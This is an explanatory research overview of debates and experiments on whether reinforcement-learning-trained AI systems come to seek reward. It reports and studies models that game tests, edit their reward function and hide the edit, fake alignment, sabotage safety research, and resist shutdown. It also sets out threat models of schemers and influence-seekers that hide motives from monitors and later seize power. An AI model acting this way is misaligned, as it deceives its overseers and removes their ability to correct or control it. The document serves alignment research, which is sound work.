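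Turner asked where the selection would come from, since no designer would throw away an impressive model for missing one reward. Cotra answered that gradient descent selects by adjusting the network a little after each result. Turner also pointed out that neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain produces reward, yet they don't do it to themselves. Like Byrnes's indifference to cocaine, this shows that knowing about a source of reward isn't enough to make someone want it. But Cotra's point is that training rewards Alex thousands of times for acting on such knowledge, and nobody has done that to the neuroscientists.

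Another commenter suggested that the drives Alex had acquired before it understood its training would keep earning nearly full reward, leaving little pressure to replace them. Cotra replied that in almost every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about reward and being a little less than forthright, which the commenter found convincing. Cotra also doubted that Alex would begin reinforcement learning without knowing what it was, since it would already have read papers on the subject and might adopt the policy of maximising reward almost at once. Turner had expected training to strengthen thoughts about the task before thoughts about reward, but had set aside systems that start as language models.

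The argument's weak point is the step from "this strategy would earn more" to "training will find it". Cotra accepts that gradient descent may miss good strategies, but thinks it rash to assume it will miss exactly the ones people want it to miss. She also describes evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would have to take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, then make many more successful predictions of this kind in different areas. The CoinRun result doesn't meet this standard, because running to the right earned full reward throughout training.

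Cotra put her own probability of doom from AI at about 25%. This is lower than "more likely than not" because her estimate isn't conditional on the three assumptions.

### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

A month after Turner's essay, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, but their argument doesn't rely on the raters' mistakes. They asked what an agent could learn about its goal from reward even if the reward were always correct. Cohen explained the argument at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

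Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions bring reward. It can form at least two hypotheses:

- Reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent.
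- Reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls this the proximal model.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. But an agent that believes the first will try to improve the world, while one that believes the second will try to control what the camera sees.

The agent can test the two hypotheses with a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the lens. The first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the second a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the first. No experiment could have favored the first hypothesis, because the agent learns every result through the reward it receives. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

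A rational agent with many steps left has good reason to run the test even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, expects the box to stay at 0.6, gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and would lose at most one step's reward by testing. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on each of the 999 remaining steps. The expected gain is 0.1 × 999 × 0.4, or about 40, compared with a loss of at most 0.6. With only five steps left, the expected gain would be 0.1 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the test wouldn't be worth it.

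AIXI faced the same choice between its bin program and its button program. What Cohen and colleagues add is a list of the conditions under which other advanced agents would behave the same way. In the interview, Cohen gives six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
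3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would let it take control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The opponent in the last condition is humanity. People would switch off an agent they caught holding paper in front of its camera, so it can secure its reward permanently only by making sure nobody can switch it off. Cohen thinks it would then devote all available resources, including energy that people want for growing food, to small reductions in risk, such as a defence against comets. Bostrom had described the same outcome for an AI that he simply assumed wanted reward.

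A designer could break the argument by building an agent that fails any one of these conditions. A chess program fails the third, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game. A short-sighted agent fails the fourth, as the example with five steps shows. Cohen has designed an agent that fails the second. It considers several plausible models of the world, judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result, and asks a human to act for it when every plan looks bad. It would not want to try anything as novel as covering the camera.

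### The assumption critics reject

Turner's objection applies to the first condition, which assumes that the trained system is looking for the source of its reward. Training may only have selected systems whose behaviour was rewarded. One of the interviewers gave the example of a breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter. The result may be a very good dog that doesn't know what a treat is.

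Cohen replied by asking whether a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Turner would presumably answer that a system can do a task superbly because it cares about the task. In a second and better reply, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. No fixed goal will serve the agent in all of them, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for. Whatever it uses in this way acts as its reward, and the agent can try to interfere with that reward. Gwern's network with the two levers is a small example of such an agent.

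This reply works for agents that have to discover their goals from a score as they go along. It's less clear that it works for a language model, which usually gets its task from a written request. Cohen suggests that an assistant might treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as its goal and then interfere with what its microphone picks up. That would be a serious failure, but the user's praise isn't the number used to train the assistant, so the assistant would be pursuing a substitute for reward.

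Cohen also thinks that part of the dispute is verbal. To him, saying that a chess program believes reward comes from winning means the same as saying that it just wants to win. In his terms, Turner's robot that cares about wrappers in the bin has an enormous bias towards the distal model. The remaining disagreement is about the third condition. Cohen expects the bias to weaken in systems that have to understand cameras and computers for their work, because the hypothesis about the camera then adds little complexity. Turner expects training to instil such biases routinely. The paper's ideal agent can't be used to settle this, because its designers, not a training process, determine how it weighs hypotheses.

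The interviewers also raised the comparison with evolution. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on what has actually happened. Sperm banks are too recent for natural selection to have adapted people's desires to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate situations like this and correct the policy before it encountered one, so he expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that don't maximise reward. This is a reasonable prediction about algorithms that train on simulated cases, but it doesn't follow that the surviving policies want reward, because a policy could handle every simulated case well for some other reason.

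Cohen called this outcome likely in practice, though he thought it might take decades to build an agent this advanced. The Decoder wrote in a popular account of the paper that people would probably not survive the release of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

### Carlsmith's four kinds of model

Cotra had left open why a model might play the training game. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made that question the centre of a long report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sorts models that do well in training by their motives. The living-room robot could be any of his four kinds:

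- A *training saint* pursues the goal that the reward process specifies. The trainer presses the button for wrappers in the bin, so this robot wants wrappers in the bin.
- A *misgeneralised non-training-gamer* pursues some other goal and pays no attention to the training. It might want to pick up red things. It might also want a clean room, even if that is what the trainer was hoping for.
- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* understands how it is being trained and wants some part of the reward process for its own sake, such as the button press.
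- A *schemer* also understands its training and aims for presses, but does so to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It might bin wrappers until people trust it with a warehouse, where it can collect foil.

Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to get results, which may differ from what engineers call an episode. If the trainer resets the robot every evening, each day looks like a separate episode. But if the adjustments for Monday's actions also depend on Tuesday's presses, training pushes the robot to plan for Tuesday. An engineer who overlooked this would underestimate how far ahead the robot plans.

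Carlsmith thinks careless human feedback is likely to lead advanced models to fake good motives, because it will reward them for doing so. He thinks it plausible that they will also play the training game, as both reward-seekers and schemers do. Two of his arguments against scheming favour the reward-seeker by comparison. The first is that training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead a model to give up reward now. A robot that misses a press because it is hiding foil for next week loses reward, while a robot that wants presses would not miss one for that reason. The second is that a schemer has to reason from its distant goal back to the need for reward, and keep checking whether to stop cooperating, which takes effort that could have gone into the task.

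These arguments aren't enough to conclude that a reward-seeker is likely, because a training saint has the same two advantages. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for worrying about schemers is that many different goals could lead to scheming, which also counts against reward-seekers. A robot that wanted foil, paperclips or the digits of pi could decide to earn presses now to gain power later. Wanting the press itself is only one of the goals that would lead to good behaviour in training, so if training picks a goal without much regard to its content, a schemer is more likely. Turner argued against this way of counting in the 2024 essay on arguments for AI risk. Carlsmith himself had warned that it can go wrong by ignoring how strongly training selects among goals.

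A model might also acquire an ordinary goal before it understands its training, and keep that goal because it already earns plenty of reward. Or training might keep changing the model's goals even after it starts trying to earn reward, so the foil collector could earn every press and still stop wanting foil. Carlsmith thinks such changes are a real problem for a schemer that behaves well to protect its goals, especially if those goals are a tangle of habits and impulses that can't be separated from its skills.

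Carlsmith's best-known estimate is a probability of about 25% that a model will be scheming, a number he says comes from his gut. It assumes a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by the standard methods of 2023. The remaining 75% covers every other possibility, so neither figure estimates how likely a model is to want reward for its own sake.

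He considers schemers the most frightening of the four, because they have the most reason to hide their motives and to sabotage safety work early on. But reward-on-the-episode seekers can also fake good motives, and might try to escape human control if that would bring reward before the episode ended. A long episode gives them more time to try. Later writers placed reward-on-the-episode seekers in the broader class of fitness-seekers, which also includes systems that want something close to reward.

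### When the system plans with a learned value function

Turner's essay was about policy-gradient methods, and Cohen's agent plans for reward by design. Byrnes has worked mainly on a case between the two. He expects that advanced AI may come to work somewhat like the human brain, which he thinks plans ahead and judges its plans with a value function learned from innate rewards. In his reply to the charge against Bostrom, he had already said that such a planner seeks a high score from its value function, which can differ from the reward. In his work on brain-like systems, he emphasises that the value function and the reward are closely connected, because the reward function keeps correcting the value function and so strongly influences what the system ends up wanting.

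Suppose the robot's value function gives 0.9 to dropping a wrapper in the bin and 0.1 to holding down the button, which it has never tried, so every plan it makes leads to the bin. Then it rolls onto the button by accident and collects 10 presses before the trainer lifts it off. With a step size of 0.5, the value of holding down the button becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × (10 − 0.1) = 5.05. The robot now prefers any plan that reaches the button to one that bins a single wrapper. A REINFORCE update after the same accident would make the robot more likely to repeat the movement in similar situations, whereas the planner can now look for a route to the button from anywhere in the house.

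Byrnes and Turner would both expect the robot to leave the button alone before the accident, even if it knew exactly what the button did. They differ over how much attention the reward function deserves. Turner regards it as a tool for shaping a network and thinks it is a mistake to look for one that is safe to maximise. Byrnes thinks choosing what to reward is one of the main ways designers determine a brain-like system's motives, even though the system may never want the reward signal itself. This doesn't reassure him, because Ev, the demigod in his story, chose sensible rewards and was still surprised by the results.

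### The claims compared

The table includes Turner for comparison. The confidence each author states applies only under the assumptions beside it.

| Author | Claim held | Main assumptions | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Learned-motive, for reward-seeking of any kind; optimality, for the takeover | A race to build powerful models, training on human feedback that scales far enough, and only basic safety measures | Takeover more likely than not; agnostic about whether reward is wanted for its own sake |
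| Cohen and colleagues | Definitional, for their ideal agent; optimality, for its takeover; Cohen extends the conclusion to trained systems | The six conditions, including no overwhelming bias towards the intended goal | A likely outcome in practice, according to Cohen |
| Carlsmith | Learned-motive, as one of four possible results of training | A goal-directed model that understands its training, built with the methods of 2023 | Playing the training game is plausible; the figure of about 25% is for scheming |
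| Byrnes | Learned-motive, depending on what the value function has learned | A brain-like system that plans with a value function and keeps learning | Reward strongly shapes what the system wants; wireheading is not certain |
| Turner | Rejects the definitional claim; accepts that a learned motive is possible | Model-free policy-gradient training | Wanting reward is not the default, though some weak value on it is likely |

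## 2025 to 2026: What researchers now expect training to select for

Cotra, Cohen and Carlsmith had each asked what training would do to a particular kind of system. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposed a general way to compare the motives that training might produce. Their behavioural selection model treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. They use it to consider which patterns would produce actions that cause training to keep those patterns.

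### Where in the chain a motive aims

The model is a diagram of causes and effects, like the ones Everitt and colleagues drew for reward tampering. A simplified version for the living-room robot has a single chain:

action → wrapper in the bin → button press → reward → stronger pattern → influence after training → foil

A pattern can aim at any link after the first. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families that could each do as well as possible in training. A *fitness-seeker* wants influence over the system's behaviour after training, or something just before that in the chain, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something further along, such as foil, and needs that influence to get it. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives that mostly aim at earlier links and together earn as much reward as the other two. The robot's kludge might combine a liking for wrappers in bins with a liking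 for the trainer's smile. A language model's kludge might include flattering users and writing a test's expected answers directly into a program.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, and 50 of them have faulty tests that can be passed only by cheating. A model that always did what the company intended would pass 950. A fitness-seeker would pass all 1,000 because it wants the reward, and a schemer would because it wants the company to keep using it. A kludge would also pass them all if it had learned the right habits of cheating. If the company later discovered the faulty tests, it would know from a perfect score that the model had cheated, but not which of the three kinds of model it had trained.

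After training, a kludge would probably cheat only in situations like those where cheating had worked before. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to score well, and a schemer would look for power. Mallen complains that people often report a model's cheating without asking which motive produced it.

All three families earn the same reward, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. A fitness-seeker has one goal that applies in every task, so training might strengthen that goal more often than a narrow habit. A schemer also has one goal, but it needs the extra reasoning that Carlsmith described. During training, the schemer never uses the part of that reasoning that would lead it to stop cooperating, so that part might fade and leave a system that seeks reward out of habit. A kludge is still possible, because its parts could be in place before the system knows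 anything about its training.

A company can also change which motives training favors. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable. A model that simply follows instructions can then pass all 1,000 tests, so models with other motives no longer score higher.

### Why literal reward is only one possibility

Mallen extended the argument in *Fitness-Seekers*, published by Redwood Research in January 2026. If reward is a plausible goal because it is simple and useful across tasks, then the goals next to it in the chain are plausible for the same reasons. Mallen describes three idealised cases but expects real systems to have messier motives.

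A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* is the type Carlsmith described. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode may not match a single conversation. If a model writes code and then receives a separate reward for confessing its mistakes, the code and the confession belong to different episodes.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares about whatever strengthens the action it is taking now. Basic policy-gradient methods strengthen an action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

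Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount. If three actions in a row earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, their returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Companies usually give a language model one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, and a system that cares about return behaves like one that cares about the total reward for the episode.

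A system that cares about its total reward can behave differently from one that cares only about the reward for its current action if developers grade some actions separately. Suppose a model writes a plan and then a program, and a person later grades the plan, and that grade counts only towards the planning step. While writing the program, the model could secretly improve the plan, raising the plan's grade by 0.3 but lowering the program's by 0.1. Only a system that cared about the total would do this.

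A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the pattern that controls the model's behaviour after release, and would give up reward to do so. Some training algorithms might favour it directly. PPO, for example, limits how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%. Suppose a return of 1 already produces the largest allowed change. A system that wants return would prefer a 50% chance of 3 to a certain 1. But the gamble would strengthen it only half as often, and by no more each time, so a system that wanted to be strengthened would take the certain 1.

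These differences affect whether developers could notice the problem. Mallen proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode. An influence-seeker should turn the offer down to protect its chance of release.

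The test works only if the system believes the offer. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does. If they do train against bad results, the next version may learn not to believe such offers. Mallen thinks developers would probably still see some evidence that a reward-seeking system was misaligned, for instance by checking its work with a careful method they had kept out of training. But that evidence might not show which motive the system had.

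Companies may also use one copy of a model to watch another for misbehaviour. A copy that wants reward for its own episode has little reason to protect the other, so Mallen expects it to report what it sees, at least while people can confirm the report. An influence-seeker might keep quiet if it thought exposing one copy would lead the company to withdraw them all.

The danger of a takeover depends partly on the length of the episode. A system that receives its reward after one short programming task has no time to overpower anyone, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough. A return-on-the-action seeker would have to cooperate with itself across separate actions, trusting that it would later share the reward with the earlier ones. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, since a system that had gained control of the reward system could reward its earlier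 actions while giving up almost nothing. An influence-seeker might behave well for years and still seize power as soon as it was confident of success, because nobody could remove it after that.

Developers who discover a reward-seeker might therefore make the problem worse by training until the evidence disappears. They could end up with an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that hides better. Mallen thinks competition could push developers to do this, because the alternatives are releasing a visibly misaligned model or falling behind. The argument doesn't show that reward-seekers will appear, and Mallen calls it far from certain that any fitness-seeker will.

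### The advantage of being there first

If several patterns earn the same reward, the most common one at the start may win. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a small mathematical model of policy-gradient training. Each pattern has a logit, and the average update to the logit is proportional to

probability of the pattern × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a language model tries to help the user in 12% of its attempts at a task and tries to score well in another 8%. Both kinds of attempt always succeed and earn a reward of 1. The other 80% fail and earn 0, so the average reward is 0.2. The update for each pattern is its share of attempts multiplied by 0.8, the difference between its reward and the average. That gives 0.096 for the helpful pattern and 0.064 for the score-seeking one. The helpful pattern's lead therefore grows, which makes its next update larger still.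 By the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, the helpful pattern accounts for about 89% of attempts and the score-seeking pattern for about 10%. If the starting shares had been swapped, the final shares would have been swapped too, and the company would have seen the same rise in success rate.

Real training uses a limited number of attempts at each step, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs start with two equally likely, equally rewarded patterns, and which one comes to dominate varies between runs. Small batches and large updates make the outcome more variable.

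Training can still come to favor cheating if cheating earns more. Suppose honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and a cheat always works. If the model at first works honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats in 1% and otherwise fails, its average reward is 0.09. Training then mostly strengthens honest work, because the update for it is 0.10 × 0.71 = 0.071, almost eight times the update for cheating, which is 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.0091. But once the model works honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work now earns slightly less than the average and cheating earns well above it, so training starts to replace honest work with cheating. A good starting point delays this shift but doesn't prevent it if training continues long enough.

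The two cases give some support to both Cotra and Pope. Pope hoped training could attach a model's motives to the human values it had already read about, and a head start for those values is enough to do this when rewards are equal. Cotra expected the graders' mistakes to determine the model's motives, and in the second case they eventually do. Geodesic presents the models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

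### A general habit against many local ones

Geodesic's models have only one task. In 2026, *Physics of RL* turned a version of Cotra's argument about varied training into equations. It sorts a model's attempts into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model reasons about wanting reward, whether for its own sake or as a means, and acts on that reasoning. In the other kind, the model relies on local skills, such as knowing how to fix a common bug.

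Training in each environment changes how often the model seeks reward, how well it does when it seeks reward, and how well it does when it doesn't. A skill improves faster if more attempts use it. Learning in one environment also carries over to others, especially similar ones.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the number of environments matters. Suppose a model starts by thinking about the grader in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 90% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. After 1,000 updates the local skill in each environment has caught up, and thinking about the grader no longer helps. To keep the arithmetic simple, the gap stays at 40 percentage points until then. With the logit for local skill fixed at 0, the average REINFORCE update from each environment to the logit for reward-seeking is

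step size × p × (1 − p) × gap

where *p* is the probability of reward-seeking. With a step size of 0.1, one environment initially adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.0004, per update.

If the reward-seeking habit carries over completely between environments and local skills don't carry over at all, three environments strengthen the habit three times as fast as one would, but each local skill still needs its 1,000 updates. By the time the local skills catch up, reward-seeking accounts for 1.6% of attempts with one environment, 4.3% with two and 89% with three. The jump is so large because the habit's growth depends on *p* in the formula, since the more often the model thinks about the grader, the more chances training has to reward it for doing so.

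If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 25 environments to reach half of all attempts. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 250. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many environments, so these points lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight boundary like this from its own equations, in which both skills improve gradually. On this model, developers can't rule out reward-seeking just by making it rare before reinforcement learning begins, because sufficiently varied training can make up for a low starting probability.

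The result assumes that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. Under these assumptions, the relation also held in simulations where the environments differed in difficulty and in how similar they were to one another. With only one environment, training can still select for reward-seeking if it starts with an advantage, or if the model improves at it much faster than at local skills.

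Both assumptions are questionable. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from task to task and has nothing to do with reward. Turner had made a similar point about the tendency to do whatever the user asked. The toy model has no third category for skills or motives like these, so it can't show that variety favours reward-seeking over them. Another commenter wanted the model to include how much training is needed to learn something. If a reward-seeker needs the local skills anyway, little would push training to add thoughts about the grader. *Physics of RL* concedes that its treatment of the two skills as unrelated is probably unrealistic, but notes that reward-seeking would become dominant more easily if it could build on what was learned for the local skills.

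There was also some confusion about what the model describes. One commenter took reward-seeking to mean wireheading and contrasted it with a health assistant that forces its user to exercise because its reward depends on heart rate and steps. The reply was that a reward-seeker might do neither, and could behave well by asking what a good grader would reward. So even if the scaling relation holds for real systems, it predicts more thinking about graders, which may or may not lead to tampering.

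### Measuring what spreads

To test such models, researchers need to measure how traits spread during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success.

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 attempts mention the grader. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%, so the average reward is 0.64. The covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.032, and dividing by 0.64 gives 0.05. If the next round copied each attempt in proportion to its reward, the share mentioning the grader would rise from 20% to 25%. Training changes a network's weights rather than copying attempts, so researchers have to check how well the equation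 fits.

One of the paper's experiments uses GRPO to train a simple table of actions instead of a neural network. GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Reward depends on a hidden measure of each action's quality. The actions also have a trait that correlates with quality but doesn't itself affect reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched these changes. If no available action had the trait, it couldn't spread.

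This supports Turner's withdrawal of the claim that reward strengthens only the computations that led to it. A model that often thinks about graders while doing good work could come to think about them more, even if those thoughts don't improve the work. The same evidence also shows that the model must already have such thoughts for this to happen.

On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare explanations they have so far argued about mostly in words. The team checked it on several models and training set-ups. They want to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that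 developers can remove the cause instead of training against the symptoms.

The framework predicts that, with the same total amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the simplified example above, each new environment added 1,000 updates, so more variety also meant more training. Suppose instead that the total is fixed at 10,000 attempts, split evenly between environments. With 10 environments, a habit that is useful in only one environment gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, and with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. A habit that is useful everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

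This prediction is awkward for companies, because varied training also makes models more capable and less reliant on accidental details of training, like where the coin sits in CoinRun. But the prediction also applies to honest attempts to follow instructions, and not every training run makes a model seek reward more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for an increase in reward-seeking during the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find one.

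### Motives that change after training

All of these models explain a system's motives by what training strengthened. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the behavioural selection model leaves out the possibility that a system could reflect on what it wants and change its mind. Mallen later agreed that this was the model's most important omission, and said that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives.

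Mallen compares this to human culture. People pick up many of their desires from those around them, and selection among their ancestors doesn't explain those desires. AI systems that remember their work and talk to one another could pass on motives in a similar way. Mallen thought that systems at the time became too incoherent over very long tasks for this to matter much, but expected it to matter more as they improved.

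Reward-seeking might be especially unlikely to survive reflection. A system that wants a high reward today has no particular reason to make sure it still wants reward tomorrow. If it also has a weak wish for something in the distant future, that wish gives it a reason to shape its later motives, so the wish could gradually take over. The idea of reward may also stop making sense in unfamiliar situations. Mallen asks what such a system would make of having full control of its own reward process, or of the stars. Training could therefore produce a reward-seeker that later turned into something else, and an experiment at the end of training would not reveal the later change.

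### What Turner still believes

Turner revised his position in December 2025, after people asked him whether reports of language models cheating on tests had proved him wrong. He still claims that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce systems whose goal is reward, that a reward function doesn't represent a system's goals in realistic settings, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily try to maximise the reward signal for its own sake.

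One of Turner's arguments for the last claim was that a system's main goal forms before the system knows about reward. He later withdrew this argument. It still seems right to him for people, who come to love their friends long before they learn how the brain's reward system works, but he says he hadn't fully appreciated in 2022 that language models already know about reward when their reinforcement learning begins.

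That is one of three reasons why Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that models have read many descriptions of clever AI systems that chase reward. A model that represents itself as a clever AI system might behave as described, which would make the fear of reward-seeking partly self-fulfilling. The third is that language models have proved easier to steer than he expected, so he thinks developers could make one prioritise reward if they tried. They could instruct a model to maximise its numerical reward, record its behaviour, and train on those records with the instruction removed.

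He still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously. His first public prediction is that nobody will publish a credible result showing a system that meets all of these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across a variety of tasks.
- The behaviour comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
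- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task doesn't count.

The second prediction is about what causes the behaviour. To disprove it, researchers would have to meet all the conditions above and also show that the behaviour didn't come from stories about AI. They could repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI, or reliably remove a model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI and find that the behaviour remained. A credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also be enough.

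Conditions this specific are useful in a dispute that has often depended on the meaning of "reward", but they are stricter than Turner's original definition of a reward optimiser, which concerned only the choice between reward and the task. A model that always took the reward when an experimenter offered it, but never interfered with the signal, would meet that definition without refuting the prediction. An influence-seeker that behaved perfectly in every test would not refute it either. Both of Turner's predictions could therefore prove correct even if many models worked mainly to please their graders.

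Turner also warns against reading too much into a model's written reasoning. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way AI systems talk in the texts it has read, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Only a fourth possibility, that it wants reward for its own sake, would contradict his essay. Bronson Schoen, who studies scheming at Apollo Research, puts more weight on what models do and write. He says that models in many environments both reason about a literal "grader" and go looking for one. It is hard to explain a model searching its files for a grader as loose language, but the behavior fits the other three explanations equally well.

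### Who still says that AI systems want reward

Turner ended his 2025 revision by saying that it is still wrong to argue that reinforcement learning is unsafe because it produces reward-maximisers by definition, and he named Yoshua Bengio as someone who makes this argument. The public evidence that Bengio does so is weak. It comes from his workshop talk and the slide that cited Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose conclusion rests on a list of conditions, not on the definition of reinforcement learning. Someone who relies on that paper can consistently claim that advanced agents meeting those conditions would take control of their reward. Their only error would be to apply the conclusion to every trained system without checking whether it met the conditions. Bengio may have done this in the talk, but the slide alone doesn't establish it.

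Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is a clearer example of someone who now holds a version of the view. In public lectures that November, he argued that current methods produce models that want high scores, according to the summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He believes that these models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to do it more cleverly. He puts the probability of a takeover at around one half if AI is built as fast and as easily as possible.

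This is the learned-motive claim, and Christiano bases it on how recent models have behaved. He and Turner disagree less than their slogans suggest. A model that lies to pass a test wants a high score in Christiano's sense, but if it leaves the reward mechanism alone, Turner would call this specification gaming. Christiano's warning would apply to any kind of fitness-seeker, and might apply to a kludge with a strong enough drive to pass tests, even if the model wouldn't choose reward over everything else.

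## 2024 to 2026: What experiments show about reward-seeking in language models

Christiano and Turner were both talking about language models, which researchers can test for reward-seeking. The CoinRun agent saw only game screens, so no test could have shown whether it wanted reward. A language model can open a file that computes its reward, write about its grader, and act differently once it learns what the grader scores highly. Since 2024, researchers have looked for each of these behaviours.

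### Editing the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns mild specification gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game for reward, beginning with the easiest. In an early task, the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist so that work it hadn't done appeared complete. In the final task, the researchers gave the model a copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward, and asked it an innocuous question about the training run. They used this task only for evaluation, counting how often the model rewrote the function.

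It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of the 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. (Turner cites the result as 8 edits in 33,000 trials, not 45.) A model trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137, so the training on gaming made tampering more likely. Retraining the first model not to game the easier tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

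Turner counts this experiment in favour of his prediction, since the model almost never took an easy chance to raise its reward. The low rate does show how little we can infer about behaviour from the optimality claim. Rewriting the function was the surest way to a high reward, but the model did it less than 0.2% of the time.

The experiment is weaker evidence about motives. A model that wanted reward might have left the file alone because it doubted that the file controlled its reward. And the 45 edits don't show that the model wanted reward, because editing a reward function is only slightly different from editing a checklist, which training had already taught it to do.

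### Cheating in real training environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a model about possible cheats, in synthetic documents or in prompts, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models. One cheat made the test program exit early with the code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass whatever the model had written.

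The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Nobody had rewarded the model for sabotage, and sabotage didn't help it pass any test, so this isn't reward-seeking in any obvious sense. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that strengthening the cheating strengthened the other behaviour too. They tested this with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its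 misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

That result is evidence against the definitional claim. Both models were trained in the same environments with the same rule for giving reward, and both learned to cheat, but one became far more hostile because a few sentences in the prompt were different. If reward were automatically the goal of any system trained on it, changing those sentences shouldn't have mattered so much. The experiment also gives little support to the learned-motive claim, since a model that hides hostile aims looks more like one of Carlsmith's schemers than like a system that wants a high score.

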